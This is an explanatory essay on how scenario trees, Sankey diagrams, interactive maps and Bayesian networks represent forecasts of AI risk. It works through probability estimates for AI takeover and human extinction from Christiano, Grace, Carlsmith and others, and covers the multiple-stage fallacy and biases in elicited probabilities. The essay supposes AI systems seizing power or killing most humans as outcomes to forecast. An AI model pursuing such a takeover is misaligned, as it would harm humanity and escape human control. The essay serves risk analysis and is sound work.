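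Carlsmith's table assigns every future to exactly one row, but the figures Paul Christiano published in 2023 overlap. One chart divided his forecasts into "good" and "irreversibly messed up". He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half.

| Statement | Probability | How Christiano divides it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
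| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% other extinction, 15% other failures |

The three headline figures add up to 88%, but that total has no meaning because a takeover that kills most people counts towards all three. To draw Christiano's beliefs as a tree, we have to divide them into outcomes that exclude each other:

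| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly fails in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

We can now add the probabilities of the rows. The two takeover rows total 22%, the two rows with mass death total 20%, and the first four rows total 46%. We can also divide the 11% for takeovers that lead to mass death by the 20% for all mass death, which makes a takeover the cause in 55% of the futures in which most humans die.

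The conversion assumes that all the takeovers happen within ten years of powerful AI, because the 46% has that deadline. Christiano told a reader that almost all of them would, although his views weren't precise enough to distinguish takeovers within ten years from takeovers at any time. The conversion also counts the death of most humans as an irreversible failure, even if the survivors could rebuild. He acknowledged treating the probability of most humans dying without a takeover as about the same as the probability of extinction.

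Even with these assumptions, one part of his tree remains unknown. He divided the 22% for takeover by who builds the AI (15% for human-built AI and 7% for later takeovers) and also by whether most humans die (11% each), but he didn't say how the two divisions overlap. The probability of a takeover by human-built AI that kills most people could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. It can't be lower than 4%, because later takeovers can account for at most 7 of the 11 percentage points for takeovers that kill most people.

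The 54% covers everything else, from utopia to a dictatorship that eventually ends. One reader answered Christiano with figures that separate ignorance from optimism: 24% for an AI takeover, 31% for doom of any kind (including takeover), 36% for a fine outcome and 33% for "???". The reader first sets aside a third of the probability for futures that fit none of the other categories. Misuse of AI, such as new weapons, ruins 10% of the remaining futures. In the rest, there is a 40% chance that AI takes over before anyone solves alignment. The probability of takeover is therefore 67% × 90% × 40%, or 24%, and misuse adds nearly 7% to make 31%. Setting aside a third lowers the figures for both doom and a fine outcome, so quoting the 31% without the 33% makes this reader sound more reassured than they are.

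Another reader split the question in two, multiplying the chance that society's response to AI is inadequate by the chance of doom if it is. The reader put the second figure above 95% but hesitated to give the first. The reader counted a response as inadequate if it turned out to be insufficient for the actual danger, so doom follows almost by definition. The second figure therefore adds little, and the forecast depends almost entirely on the first, which the reader didn't supply. A branch is more informative if people can tell which way it went without already knowing the outcome.

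Christiano considered a condition closer to that standard, a world in which nobody tries to prevent a takeover. He thought human-built AI would have about a 50% chance of taking over in that world, compared with 15% when he allowed for the efforts people would make. But he found the condition ambiguous, because it is hard to separate efforts to prevent a takeover from a company's ordinary efforts to make a good product.

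### What Christiano says now

By September 2026, when Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit, he saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). In November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He put that risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

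In an interview a week later, which Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he said he thought the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

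None of these numbers can replace the 22% in the 2023 table. That figure had no calendar date and allowed for any efforts to reduce the danger, whereas the coin-flip estimate covers three years and assumes that nobody slows down. The definition of takeover has also changed slightly. In 2023 Christiano described a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people. In Toronto he described AI systems that pursue goals and that humans can't stop, a definition that could include a benevolent ruler.

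His closest comparable estimate from 2023 was a 50% chance of a takeover if the world made no effort to avoid one. He now gives about the same odds for the next three years alone, on the milder assumption that development stays fast, so he seems to have become much more worried.

The interview also shows how easily conditions get mixed up. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Under the same condition, he put the chance of takeover at "significantly more than" 10%. If only a superintelligence could take over, dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that a superintelligence built within the year would take over within that year. The result is significantly more than 30%. His 10% for takeover can't be used in this calculation because it allows for a slowdown.

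### Grace's fractions of worlds

Conditions are easier to keep track of when each question includes them. *AI Probability Trees* includes a tree based on an interview with Katja Grace, the lead author of AI Impacts' survey of researchers. For most of its questions, the answer is a fraction of the worlds that remain after the previous answer. Starting with 10,000 imaginary worlds turns her percentages into counts.

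| Question about the world by 2040 | Grace's answer | Worlds that continue | Worlds that stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI tools run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff? | 50% yes | 5,000 | 5,000: AI is good but not godlike |
| Do AI agents control most resources, directly or through AI tools? | 70% yes | 3,500 | 1,500: AI is highly competent but has no agency |
| Do the agents achieve their goals? | 90% yes | 3,150 | 350: many AI systems block one another |
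| Are the goals bad? | 50% yes | 1,575 | 1,575: anything from a comfortable world to utopia |

In the last step, Grace gives a 25% chance that policy delays the most advanced AI by ten years, and estimates that such a delay would reduce the badness by 30%. Multiplying these gives 7.5%, so policy saves 118 of the remaining 1,575 worlds and the other 1,457 end in doom.

*AI Probability Trees* presents the final outcomes as mutually exclusive and complete, but their probabilities (50%, 15%, 4%, 16%, 12% and 15%) add up to 112%. The 12% for "saved by policy" should be 1.2% by the tree's own numbers, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point. The mistake makes policy look ten times as effective as Grace's answers imply.

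The policy step also has a deeper problem, because its 30% reduction in badness is ambiguous. It could mean that a delay prevents three in ten bad outcomes, which is how the tree uses it, or that every bad outcome becomes 30% less bad. In the second case, a delay prevents no dooms, and the figure belongs on a scale of desirability rather than on a branch. A ten-year delay would also make a "yes" to the first question less likely, since that question has a deadline of 2040. If Grace had already allowed for policy when she gave her 50%, the tree includes its effect twice.

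Grace's explanation of her 90% contains a smaller tree. She gave AI a chance of between 0.1% and 10% of taking power very fast. If that didn't happen, she thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that agents much smarter than humans would take all the power in the long run. The total is 82% at the top of her range (10% + 90% × 80%) and about 80% at the bottom. The 90% in the main tree is higher, perhaps because it is conditional on agents already controlling most resources.

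Grace first answered 25% to the question about bad goals, then changed it to 50% because the results seemed too low overall. With her first answer, the probability of doom would have been about 7% instead of 15%. Adjusting a branch this way is acceptable, because a forecaster whose answers conflict with her overall judgement has to change one or the other, and the tree at least makes the conflict visible. But the 15% partly reflects what Grace already believed, so the tree can't count as independent support for it.

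### Blocks, networks and flows

The same numbers can look very different depending on how someone draws them. Within days of Christiano publishing his 2023 figures, readers drew several versions of them because they found the original list hard to picture.

One reader laid out Christiano's estimates in a spreadsheet with 100 rows, each representing one percentage point. Each statement became a block as tall as its probability, and overlapping statements sat side by side in the same rows. All the rows for takeover were therefore also rows for an irreversibly ruined future, which had a taller block, and the block for mass death covered some rows with takeover and some without. This picture keeps Christiano's wording and makes it easy to see which of his estimates overlap.

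But every block needs a position, even when Christiano hadn't given one. The block for the 11% for deaths in a takeover could go anywhere among the 22 rows for takeover, though the reader noted only that it could move up or down a row or two. At the top of those rows, all 11 points come from AI that humans build, while at the bottom, 7 of them come from AI that other AI builds.

Someone else turned the figures into an interactive model, a network of questions whose probabilities users can inspect and change. Such a model needs a conditional probability at each fork, and Christiano had given mostly totals. One way to supply them is to ask about takeover first:

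- AI takes over with 22% probability, and if it does, most humans die in half of the cases (11/22).
- If AI doesn't take over, most humans die in 11.5% of cases (9/78).
- If neither happens, humanity irreversibly fails in some other way in 21.7% of cases (15/69).

These probabilities reproduce all the totals, but Christiano never stated the 11.5% or the 21.7%, and he might have rejected them if asked. Unlike the blocks, the network gives critics specific numbers to dispute, but some of them come from the person who drew it. The person who shared the network online called it messier than a static picture that accompanied it.

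A third approach is the Sankey diagram, in which bands split and join, each as wide as the quantity it represents. A reader who drew Christiano's figures this way pointed out two advantages. The diagram doesn't have to show a split where Christiano hadn't given one. Its bands can also rejoin, so deaths from takeover and deaths from other causes merge into a single band for "most humans die", an outcome that an ordinary tree would show at two separate tips.

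A Sankey diagram of Carlsmith's six claims would start as a band representing 100%. A band of 35% would leave at the first claim, one of 13% at the second and one of 31% at the third. About a fifth of the original width would continue past the third claim, and about a twentieth would remain after the sixth. A reader could see immediately that most of Carlsmith's optimism comes from the first and third claims, whereas finding this in an ordinary tree with equally thick lines takes some arithmetic.

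Small probabilities are hard to see in this kind of drawing. If the full band were 10 centimetres wide, the 0.3% for disempowerment that isn't catastrophic would be about 0.3 millimetres wide. Readers also can't tell where a merged band came from unless the maker colours its parts by origin. Without colours, merging the 11% and 9% bands hides the fact that a takeover is the more common cause.

### A tree that readers can operate

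In the *Map of AI futures* (2024), white boxes contain questions, grey boxes contain intermediate states of the world, and red, yellow and green boxes contain bad, ambiguous and good outcomes. For each question, the user sets a slider to the probability of an answer, assuming the world has reached that point. The map then multiplies the probabilities along the lines, adds them where lines meet, and updates a chart of the total probability of bad, ambiguous and good outcomes.

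For any box, the calculation is:

P(box) = sum, over all lines into it, of P(the box where the line starts) × P(taking that line from there)

The map's settings can make likely paths bolder and unlikely ones fainter. Setting the minimum opacity to zero makes impossible branches disappear. The boldness of the lines gives some of the information that a Sankey diagram provides, although a reader can't measure a probability from it.

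Clicking on a box sets its probability to 100% and restarts the calculation there, so the chart shows what would follow if the world reached that box. In Carlsmith's chain, restarting after the trillion-dollar disaster would raise the probability of catastrophe from 5.1% to 38%, because only the last two claims would remain uncertain. Users can thus see how worried they should be, by their own estimates, after a particular event. The restart only works forwards, so clicking on a red outcome doesn't show which path probably led to it.

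The map is strictly a network, not a tree, because its paths can merge. Merging keeps the number of sliders manageable, since a true tree would need a separate copy of every later question for each way of reaching it. But a merged question has the same probability whichever path leads to it.

One user thought the chance of solving alignment would be very different with a pause in AI development than without one, and wanted separate branches for the two cases. Suppose this user gives a pause a 30% chance, and gives researchers a 60% chance of solving alignment after a pause and a 30% chance without one. The overall probability of solving alignment is then (30% × 60%) + (70% × 30%), or 39%. If both paths lead to the same question, setting its slider to 39% gives the right total.

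The map would then give wrong probabilities as soon as the user explored it. If the user restarted after the pause, the chance of solving alignment would still be 39%, when it should be 60%. If the user raised the chance of a pause to 80%, the chance of solving alignment would also stay at 39%, when it should rise to 54%. The map would show pausing as having no effect on alignment, although the user believes that it at least doubles the odds of success.

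Another user filled in the sliders and got 8.9% for extinction, 1.1% for a good outcome and 90% for ambiguous ones, whereas the user's own overall beliefs were 10%, 88% and 2%. The two forecasts nearly agree about extinction and differ almost entirely in how they divide the rest between good and ambiguous outcomes. The user suspected that the map was missing some important paths or framed them in an unfamiliar way. The map may also colour yellow many futures that the user would call utopia.

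The map's creator, who doesn't claim to be an AI expert, offers it as a way to start conversations. Users can share their estimates through a personal link, and anyone can copy the code and change the questions by editing the text in one file. The creator had planned to add a comparison of two people's estimates and more boxes about risks from interactions between many AI systems, but ran out of time. The larger tree in Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate*, from AI Safety Camp 2026, also lets users set their own probabilities.

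### Stories that branch and quizzes that end

Some scenarios branch like trees but have no probabilities on their branches. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows the development of AI until a company has to decide whether to slow down, then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI kills nearly all humans, and in the "slowdown" ending, a small group of people keeps control of it.

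If a story forks into two endings, they aren't necessarily equally likely. Their probabilities may not even add up to 100%, because the world may never reach the fork, or something may happen there that neither ending describes. Each of the many events before the fork could also have gone differently, so the story can be improbable even if every step is likely, like the "mainline" stories of The Uncertain Future's users. To turn the story into a tree, you would need to draw the alternatives to each event and give them probabilities. The tree would be much harder to read, and a detailed story can still help people imagine how one thing might lead to another.

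Quizzes use the reader's answers to choose an ending. The *Singularity Possibilities Map* draws each reader's questions from a pool of about 50, then describes the ending and how the events leading to it would affect someone in the reader's profession. Its creator chose the possibilities that come up most persistently in online discussions of AI, and acknowledged the limitations of multiple-choice questions. A similar tool has 14 sliders for beliefs about the next decade and assigns each user to one of 13 types of future. *Why I Built an AI Futures Framework Instead of Writing Another Prediction* explains that the tool's aim is to understand what other people think, not to predict anything.

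Multiple-choice answers discard the reader's uncertainty, because someone who is 51% sure of an answer follows the same path as someone who is 99% sure. Choosing the most likely answer to every question also doesn't always lead to the most likely ending. Someone who shared Carlsmith's beliefs and took his six claims as a quiz would answer "yes" to the first (65%), "yes" to the second (80%) and "no" to the third (60%). They would end at a future where safe systems are not much harder to build, which has a probability of 31%. But their first answer would have excluded the most likely ending, in which nobody can build or afford APS systems by 2070 (35%).

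## How much does the shape of a tree change the answer?

A forecaster with perfectly consistent beliefs would get the same probability for an outcome from every correctly drawn tree. Real forecasters form many of their answers only when asked, so the same person can get different probabilities for that outcome from two trees with different questions.

The two simplest shapes are a chain and a set of separate routes. In a chain, several things must all happen, so each added step lowers the probability of the outcome unless that step is certain. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. With separate routes, any one is enough, so each added route raises the probability. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in three independent ways, each with a 10% chance. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, which leaves a 27.1% chance of catastrophe. Ten such routes would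 give 65%.

These totals depend on the routes being independent. The total would be 30% if no two of the three could happen together, and 10% if all three required the same breakthrough and always happened together.

Carlsmith's six claims give about a 5% chance of catastrophe, and catastrophe is avoided if any one of them is false. Someone who is moderately unsure about every claim in such a chain will conclude that catastrophe is unlikely. The same person might conclude that survival is unlikely if the chain instead listed the steps needed for survival.

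### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 Nate Silver, who later devised the TRS, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies out to 1.6%. By early 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out that Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

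Yudkowsky called the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In his view, people judge the later stages by what they believe now, rather than by what they would believe if the earlier stages had happened. They also overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. And because they avoid probabilities close to 100%, anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. To give a 90% chance to an event that requires six stages, a forecaster has to average more than 98% per stage, which sounds overconfident.

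A small example shows how much the first of these errors can matter. Suppose three things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and all of them depend on whether AI is hard to control, which has a 50% chance. If it is hard, each thing goes wrong with 80% probability. If it is easy, each goes wrong with 20% probability. Each then has a 50% chance overall, and a careless forecaster multiplies 50% by itself three times to get 12.5%. The correct answer is about twice as high:

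(50% × 0.8³) + (50% × 0.2³) = 26%

A chain gives the same answer if she uses the right conditional probabilities of failure, which are 50%, 68% and 76%. They rise because each failure is evidence that AI is hard to control. After two failures, the chance that AI is hard to control has risen from 50% to 94%, so a third failure is likely.

Yudkowsky doubts that people can mentally adjust this far, even when they know they should. His most severe example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional and he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of how the method performed before anyone called it a fallacy.

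One commenter explained why careful conditioning might still not be enough. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, it would likely be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds at nearly every later stage. Kaufman had about 30 probabilities to adjust for possibilities like that. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, defended the method, recalling that the tournament's top forecasters used such breakdowns all the time.

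### Soares's criticism and Carlsmith's reply

Nate Soares made the same criticism of Carlsmith's 2021 report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will drift towards a total probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for the six claims and 12.5% for a three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith got about 5% from both, and Soares worried that this number was mostly a product of the method.

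Carlsmith's figures don't fit that explanation neatly. If he had put similar middling probabilities on every step of both chains, the shorter chain would have given a much higher total. His typical step was about 61% in the six-step chain and about 37% in the three-step one, and each chain multiplies out to about 5%. He was evidently allowing for the number of steps. But he knew his first answer when he wrote the second, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

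Soares tried both chains on himself. His three-step figures of 85%, 95% and 95% multiplied to 77%, and his six-step figures multiplied to 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he, too, hadn't raised the later probabilities enough. But he rounded his figures to the nearest 5%, and rounding alone could produce a difference of that size.

The number of steps can't explain the gap between Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, since both figures come from a three-step chain. Carlsmith thought the gap arose mainly because he was more optimistic about many separate questions, including how easy alignment is, how suddenly AI improves, and how competently society responds.

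Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a case for survival, because people may think it virtuous to be sceptical of any claim put to them. Soares replied that this didn't address his criticism, because it turned a chain to catastrophe into separate routes to survival, and middling probabilities on six routes automatically make survival look almost certain. He wanted to see a chain for survival as well. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%.

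Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but objected that humanity might survive without all three. For instance, a research community that wasn't especially competent could still solve a fairly easy problem. The survival chain therefore leaves out routes to survival, just as Soares feared that the original chain left out routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith thought his own omissions were modest, because nearly every story of an AI takeover involves strong incentives to build dangerous systems and a hard alignment problem. He doubted that the exceptions accounted for anywhere near half the danger.

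Carlsmith's more general reply was that some arguments do depend on several things all happening. To estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should break the prediction into steps and multiply their probabilities. The skill is in choosing steps that reflect how many separate things have to happen. When one factor affects several steps, Carlsmith would make it a step of its own. Trump's chances might have depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, so a forecaster should have asked that directly.

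Soares agreed that some arguments have this structure and others don't. But he thought that survival was the outcome that needed several things to go right, and that Carlsmith's estimate of the danger was much too low because he had drawn catastrophe as the chain instead.

### A five-stage chain and its missing routes

The same dispute came up again over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, listed five ways to avoid doom. He gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training aligns them, 70% that better methods work if ordinary training doesn't, 60% that an alarming near miss leads people to shut AI down, and 20% that AI proves unable to defeat humanity. The remaining chance of doom is

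90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% = 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said that he was assuming the earlier safeguards had failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that saying you assume this doesn't mean you have done so. The two 70% estimates may illustrate Harms's concern. If ordinary training fails to align AI, alignment is probably harder than expected, which should also reduce confidence in the better methods. If that lowered the second 70% to 50%, the total would rise to 4.3%. But the 70% could already include such a reduction, if Bentham's Bulldog would otherwise have given those methods 85%.

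Harms also gave an example of a chain that exaggerates danger. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next 100 years, and a forecaster gives a 99% chance of survival for each year. The chance of surviving all of them is 37%, so the chance of doom is 63%. A forecaster who knows nothing special about 2093 may consider 99% cautious for that year, but using it for every year produces an extreme conclusion.

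He also thought the five-stage chain missed several routes, including people using an aligned AI to do something terrible, one rogue system causing a disaster while most others behave well, and humans gradually losing influence. Bentham's Bulldog had separately put the chance of catastrophe from the first of these, misuse, at 8%, about three times the chain's total of 2.6%.

A chain is sound if each probability takes into account what the forecaster would have learned from the earlier steps, and if every step is necessary or she adds an estimate for the routes that skip it. She can test the chain by merging two neighbouring steps and estimating the probability of the merged step afresh. She can also draw a chain for the opposite outcome, add the routes that skip its steps, and check whether the two totals add up to 100%. If they don't, she has to decide which of her estimates she trusts least.

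### What people do with missing branches

Psychologists have studied these problems with fault trees, which sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012) reports a series of experiments in which people estimated what share of the cases in which a car fails to start belonged to each branch. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and all other problems.

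The group that saw the full tree put about 8% on "all other problems" and 39% on the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. A second group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 47% on "all other problems", but they put only 14%. Most of that 39% went to the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics also moved too little probability to the last branch.

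*Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) later tested three explanations for this. People may not think of causes that the tree leaves out, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust the person who drew the tree to have listed everything important. The researchers varied how credible the tree's source seemed, and separately observed which causes people came up with and where they put them. The main problem was that people didn't think of the missing causes, and uncertainty about where causes belonged made it worse.

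Makers of AI trees therefore can't fix an incomplete list just by adding a branch called "something else". Forecasters will probably give that branch too low a probability unless they first take time to think about what it might contain. They also have less experience to draw on than the mechanics, who had seen many cars that wouldn't start.

### What people do with divided branches

Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people considered a cause more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Fox and Clemen (2005) may explain this in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, where they found that people's probabilities lean towards an even split over whatever categories they see. They suggest that people start by giving every category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know.

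A simple formula describes this:

stated probability = (w × belief) + ((1 − w) × 1/n)

Here n is the number of categories, and w is the weight a person gives to their own belief rather than to the even split. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and w is 0.8. If the question has two answers, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", she will state 18%. If catastrophe is one of five outcomes, she will state 12%. If the maker then divides catastrophe into three kinds, making seven outcomes in all, her answers for those three will add up to 16.6%, although her belief is still 10%.

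This also helps explain why long chains give low totals. Each step in a chain is a yes-or-no question, so the even split is 50%. Someone whose true conditional probability is 95% at each of six steps should get a total of 74%. With the same w of 0.8, she would state 86% at each step and get 40%.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* explores how a model of this kind could help reduce the bias. Its reasoning suits questions about dates. Suppose the forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of transformative AI before 2040 and a 30% chance before 2050, which implies a 10% chance that it arrives between those dates. She would state 18% if asked only whether it will arrive in that decade, yes or no, but 26% and 34% if asked about each deadline separately. The two deadline answers contain the same pull towards 50%, so subtracting one from the other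 removes it and leaves 8%, which is much closer to her belief.

Dividing scenarios into finer parts can even push their total probability above 100%. Philip Tetlock, who studied political experts' forecasts for two decades, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that this happened when experts considered detailed possible futures for countries such as Canada. As the experts split broad possibilities into more specific ones, they gave the parts a higher combined probability than they had given the whole. The usually better forecasters were the most affected, because they were more willing to imagine several different futures.

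These results make the biases in AI trees hard to predict. A long chain of yes-or-no questions tends to make the total for its final outcome too low, while a detailed list of ways to reach that outcome tends to make it too high. There may be no neutral way to divide the possibilities. *How Many Alternatives?* points out that in many practical decisions people can't agree on the list of outcomes, or know that it is incomplete. The best a forecaster can do may be to answer with two different lists and compare the totals.

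### Two forecasters whose tools surprised them

A long chain of questions could explain why the *Map of AI futures* user who put the chance of utopia at 88% got only 1.1% for good outcomes. If a good outcome required six favourable answers in a row, the user would need to average nearly 98% per answer to reach 88%. An average of 47% would give 1.1%. Someone who expects things to go well overall may still set many sliders near the middle, especially on unfamiliar questions.

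The map nearly matched the user's own figure for extinction, so anyone who checked only p(doom) would have missed the problem. If the map's questions cover the possibilities properly, the mismatch means that the user's answers to them and the user's overall view can't both be right. It doesn't prove that the map was wrong, because 88% was itself a quick overall judgement.

Liam Robins, a blogger, has publicly revised the structure of his model, and this affected his estimate much more than any new belief about AI did. He started from the "Doom Train", a list of 11 claims that people make against AI doom, compiled by Liron Shapira, host of the *Doom Debates* show. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) gave probabilities for these claims and combined them in a flowchart, which put the chance of doom at 30.63%.

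He then multiplied this figure by 0.75 because past predictions of humanity's end had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters saw little danger, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't seem alarmed. The result on 12 June 2025 was 2.76%. The notes to Shapira's interview with him list the same post under the title "My P(doom) is 3.38%", with an update on 23 June, so both figures for 2025 are genuine. The flowchart's result had risen to about 37.5%, and the three adjustments together still multiplied it by 0.09.

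A commenter pointed out that these adjustments largely determined the answer. Even if Robins had been certain of doom after considering the 11 claims, the adjustments would have reduced his estimate to 9%. He also mistakenly multiplied his probability by them. He called them Bayes factors, which measure how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another and should be multiplied by odds. His probability of 37.5% is equivalent to odds of 0.6 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.054 to 1, or a probability of 5.1%, about one and a half times his 3.38%. He also treated the three adjustments as separate pieces of evidence, although superforecasters had probably already considered the long record of failed predictions.

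By August 2026, Robins's flowchart gave 42.22%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), he dropped the adjustments for history and for the attitudes of developers and governments. He kept the superforecasters' median estimate, a 0.88% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, but averaged it with his own, giving theirs a weight of 60%. His new total was (0.6 × 0.88%) + (0.4 × 42.22%) = 17.42%.

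Applying each rule to each year's flowchart result separates the two changes:

| Result from the flowchart | 2025 rule: multiply by 0.09 | 2026 rule: average with superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (June 2025) | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 42.2% (August 2026) | 3.8% | 17.4% |

If Robins had kept the old rule, his new beliefs would have raised his total by less than half a percentage point, while the new rule alone would have raised it by about 12 points. He acknowledges that most of the increase came from changing the model, and he gives reasons for the change. For example, he no longer thinks officials' silence was evidence that they had considered the danger and found it small.

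The new rule also depends on how Robins averages the two estimates, a choice that matters about as much. He acknowledges that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have adjusted his probability on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, with the same estimates and weights, would give 4.9% instead of 17.4%. The ordinary average stays high because a 40% weight on 42% contributes 17 points, however small the other estimate is. The two estimates also describe different things, since the superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Reporting the result to two decimal places therefore suggests more precision than it has.

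### Networks for shared causes

When one factor affects several branches, a Bayesian network can represent it once. Each box is an uncertain factor, and an arrow from one box to another means that the first factor affects the probabilities of the second factor's outcomes. Each box has a table that lists those probabilities for every combination of outcomes in the boxes that point to it. To find the probability of a complete set of outcomes, one for each factor, multiply the matching entries from all the tables.

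The earlier example would have a box for "AI is hard to control" with arrows to three boxes for the things that could go wrong. The first box needs one number (50%), and each of the others needs two (80% and 20%). Software can then calculate the second and third conditional probabilities in the forecaster's chain (68% and 76%), so she no longer has to work them out herself.

The network also shows how she should revise her probabilities after each event. If the first thing goes wrong, the probability that AI is hard to control rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability of each remaining failure rises from 50% to 68%. The *Map of AI futures* can't make these revisions because its sliders are fixed.

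Carlsmith suggested several factors that might link the steps of his argument, including a fast and concentrated rise in AI's abilities and a general lack of competence in society. He also pointed out that the difficulty of alignment and when advanced AI arrives can be linked in a forecaster's mind even if they are unrelated in the world. If Yudkowsky turns out to be right about one, she has more reason to trust him about the other. She could represent this with a box for whether his general picture of AI is right, with arrows to every claim on which he has a strong view.

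The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which published a report in 2022, built a network by hand to show how the main hypotheses in the debate about AI risk depend on each other. The network was meant to help people see which disagreements led to different conclusions. Turning a long written argument into a network takes a lot of expert work because the text rarely includes every link and probability the network needs.

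In the master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tries to have a language model do much of that work. The model first extracts the claims in a text and the connections between them, then adds probabilities. Software turns the result into an interactive network. Keeping the two stages separate lets a person check the structure before the model adds probabilities. Meyer tested the method on Carlsmith's report and compared automatic extractions with ones that people made by hand.

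Such comparisons have no single correct answer, since two careful readers can draw different networks from the same argument. Meyer writes of "the chimera of ground truth". Numbers are easier to check, but they can also be wrong. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the thesis, summarises Carlsmith's argument through the MTAIR model and lists 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65% for its six premises. Only the third and fourth match the figures in Carlsmith's own chain. The six multiply to 6.4%, but the chapter gives the total as about 5%. Anyone using a network based on someone else's argument should therefore check its numbers against the original.

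Even a correct network can require more probabilities than anyone has opinions about. A chain with ten steps needs ten. If ten yes-or-no events all depend on one shared cause, the network needs 21, whereas a tree that allowed for every possible connection between those events would need 1,023. But the network's tables grow quickly as arrows are added. A box with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination, and few people have a considered view on what happens if the first, third and fourth causes are present and the others aren't. Modellers can avoid this by assuming that each cause works independently, as in the example of three 10% routes, but then they have to defend that assumption.

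Networks are also harder to read. With Carlsmith's chain, a sceptical reader can change one figure and redo the multiplication on a calculator. In a network, the probability of catastrophe is a sum over many combinations of answers, up to 1,024 for ten yes-or-no boxes, so readers need software. A network's arrows also can't form a loop, so if accidents lead to regulation and regulation reduces accidents, the modeller has to draw separate boxes for each period. A network with a missing cause is as incomplete as a pruned fault tree, but it looks more thorough.

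A tree can represent a few shared causes as well as a network can if it branches on them first. The forecaster in the earlier example could start with two branches, one for AI that is hard to control and one for AI that is easy to control, and draw a short chain on each. The first chain gives a 51.2% chance of catastrophe and the second gives 0.8%. Each branch has a 50% chance, so the total is 26%, the same as in the network, and a reader can check it by hand.

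## How can a picture show uncertainty about the probabilities themselves?

Every probability on a scenario tree is a guess, and some guesses are much firmer than others. A forecaster who writes 60% on a branch might have written 50% or 70% on another day, but the reader sees only "60%". The maker of the tree can put a range on each branch and calculate a range for the total, but first has to decide what the ranges mean.

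### What a range around a probability means

Suppose the invented forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. She gives catastrophe a 50% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy, so her overall probability is 30%. She would pay 30 pence for a ticket worth £1 if catastrophe happened, assuming she could collect. Her doubt about which figure is right doesn't affect that price, but her probability would move to 50% or 10% if she learned how hard AI is to control. Someone else might say 30% because they think the outcome depends on a chance event that nobody can foresee. They would pay the same price, but learning how hard AI is to control would not change their probability.

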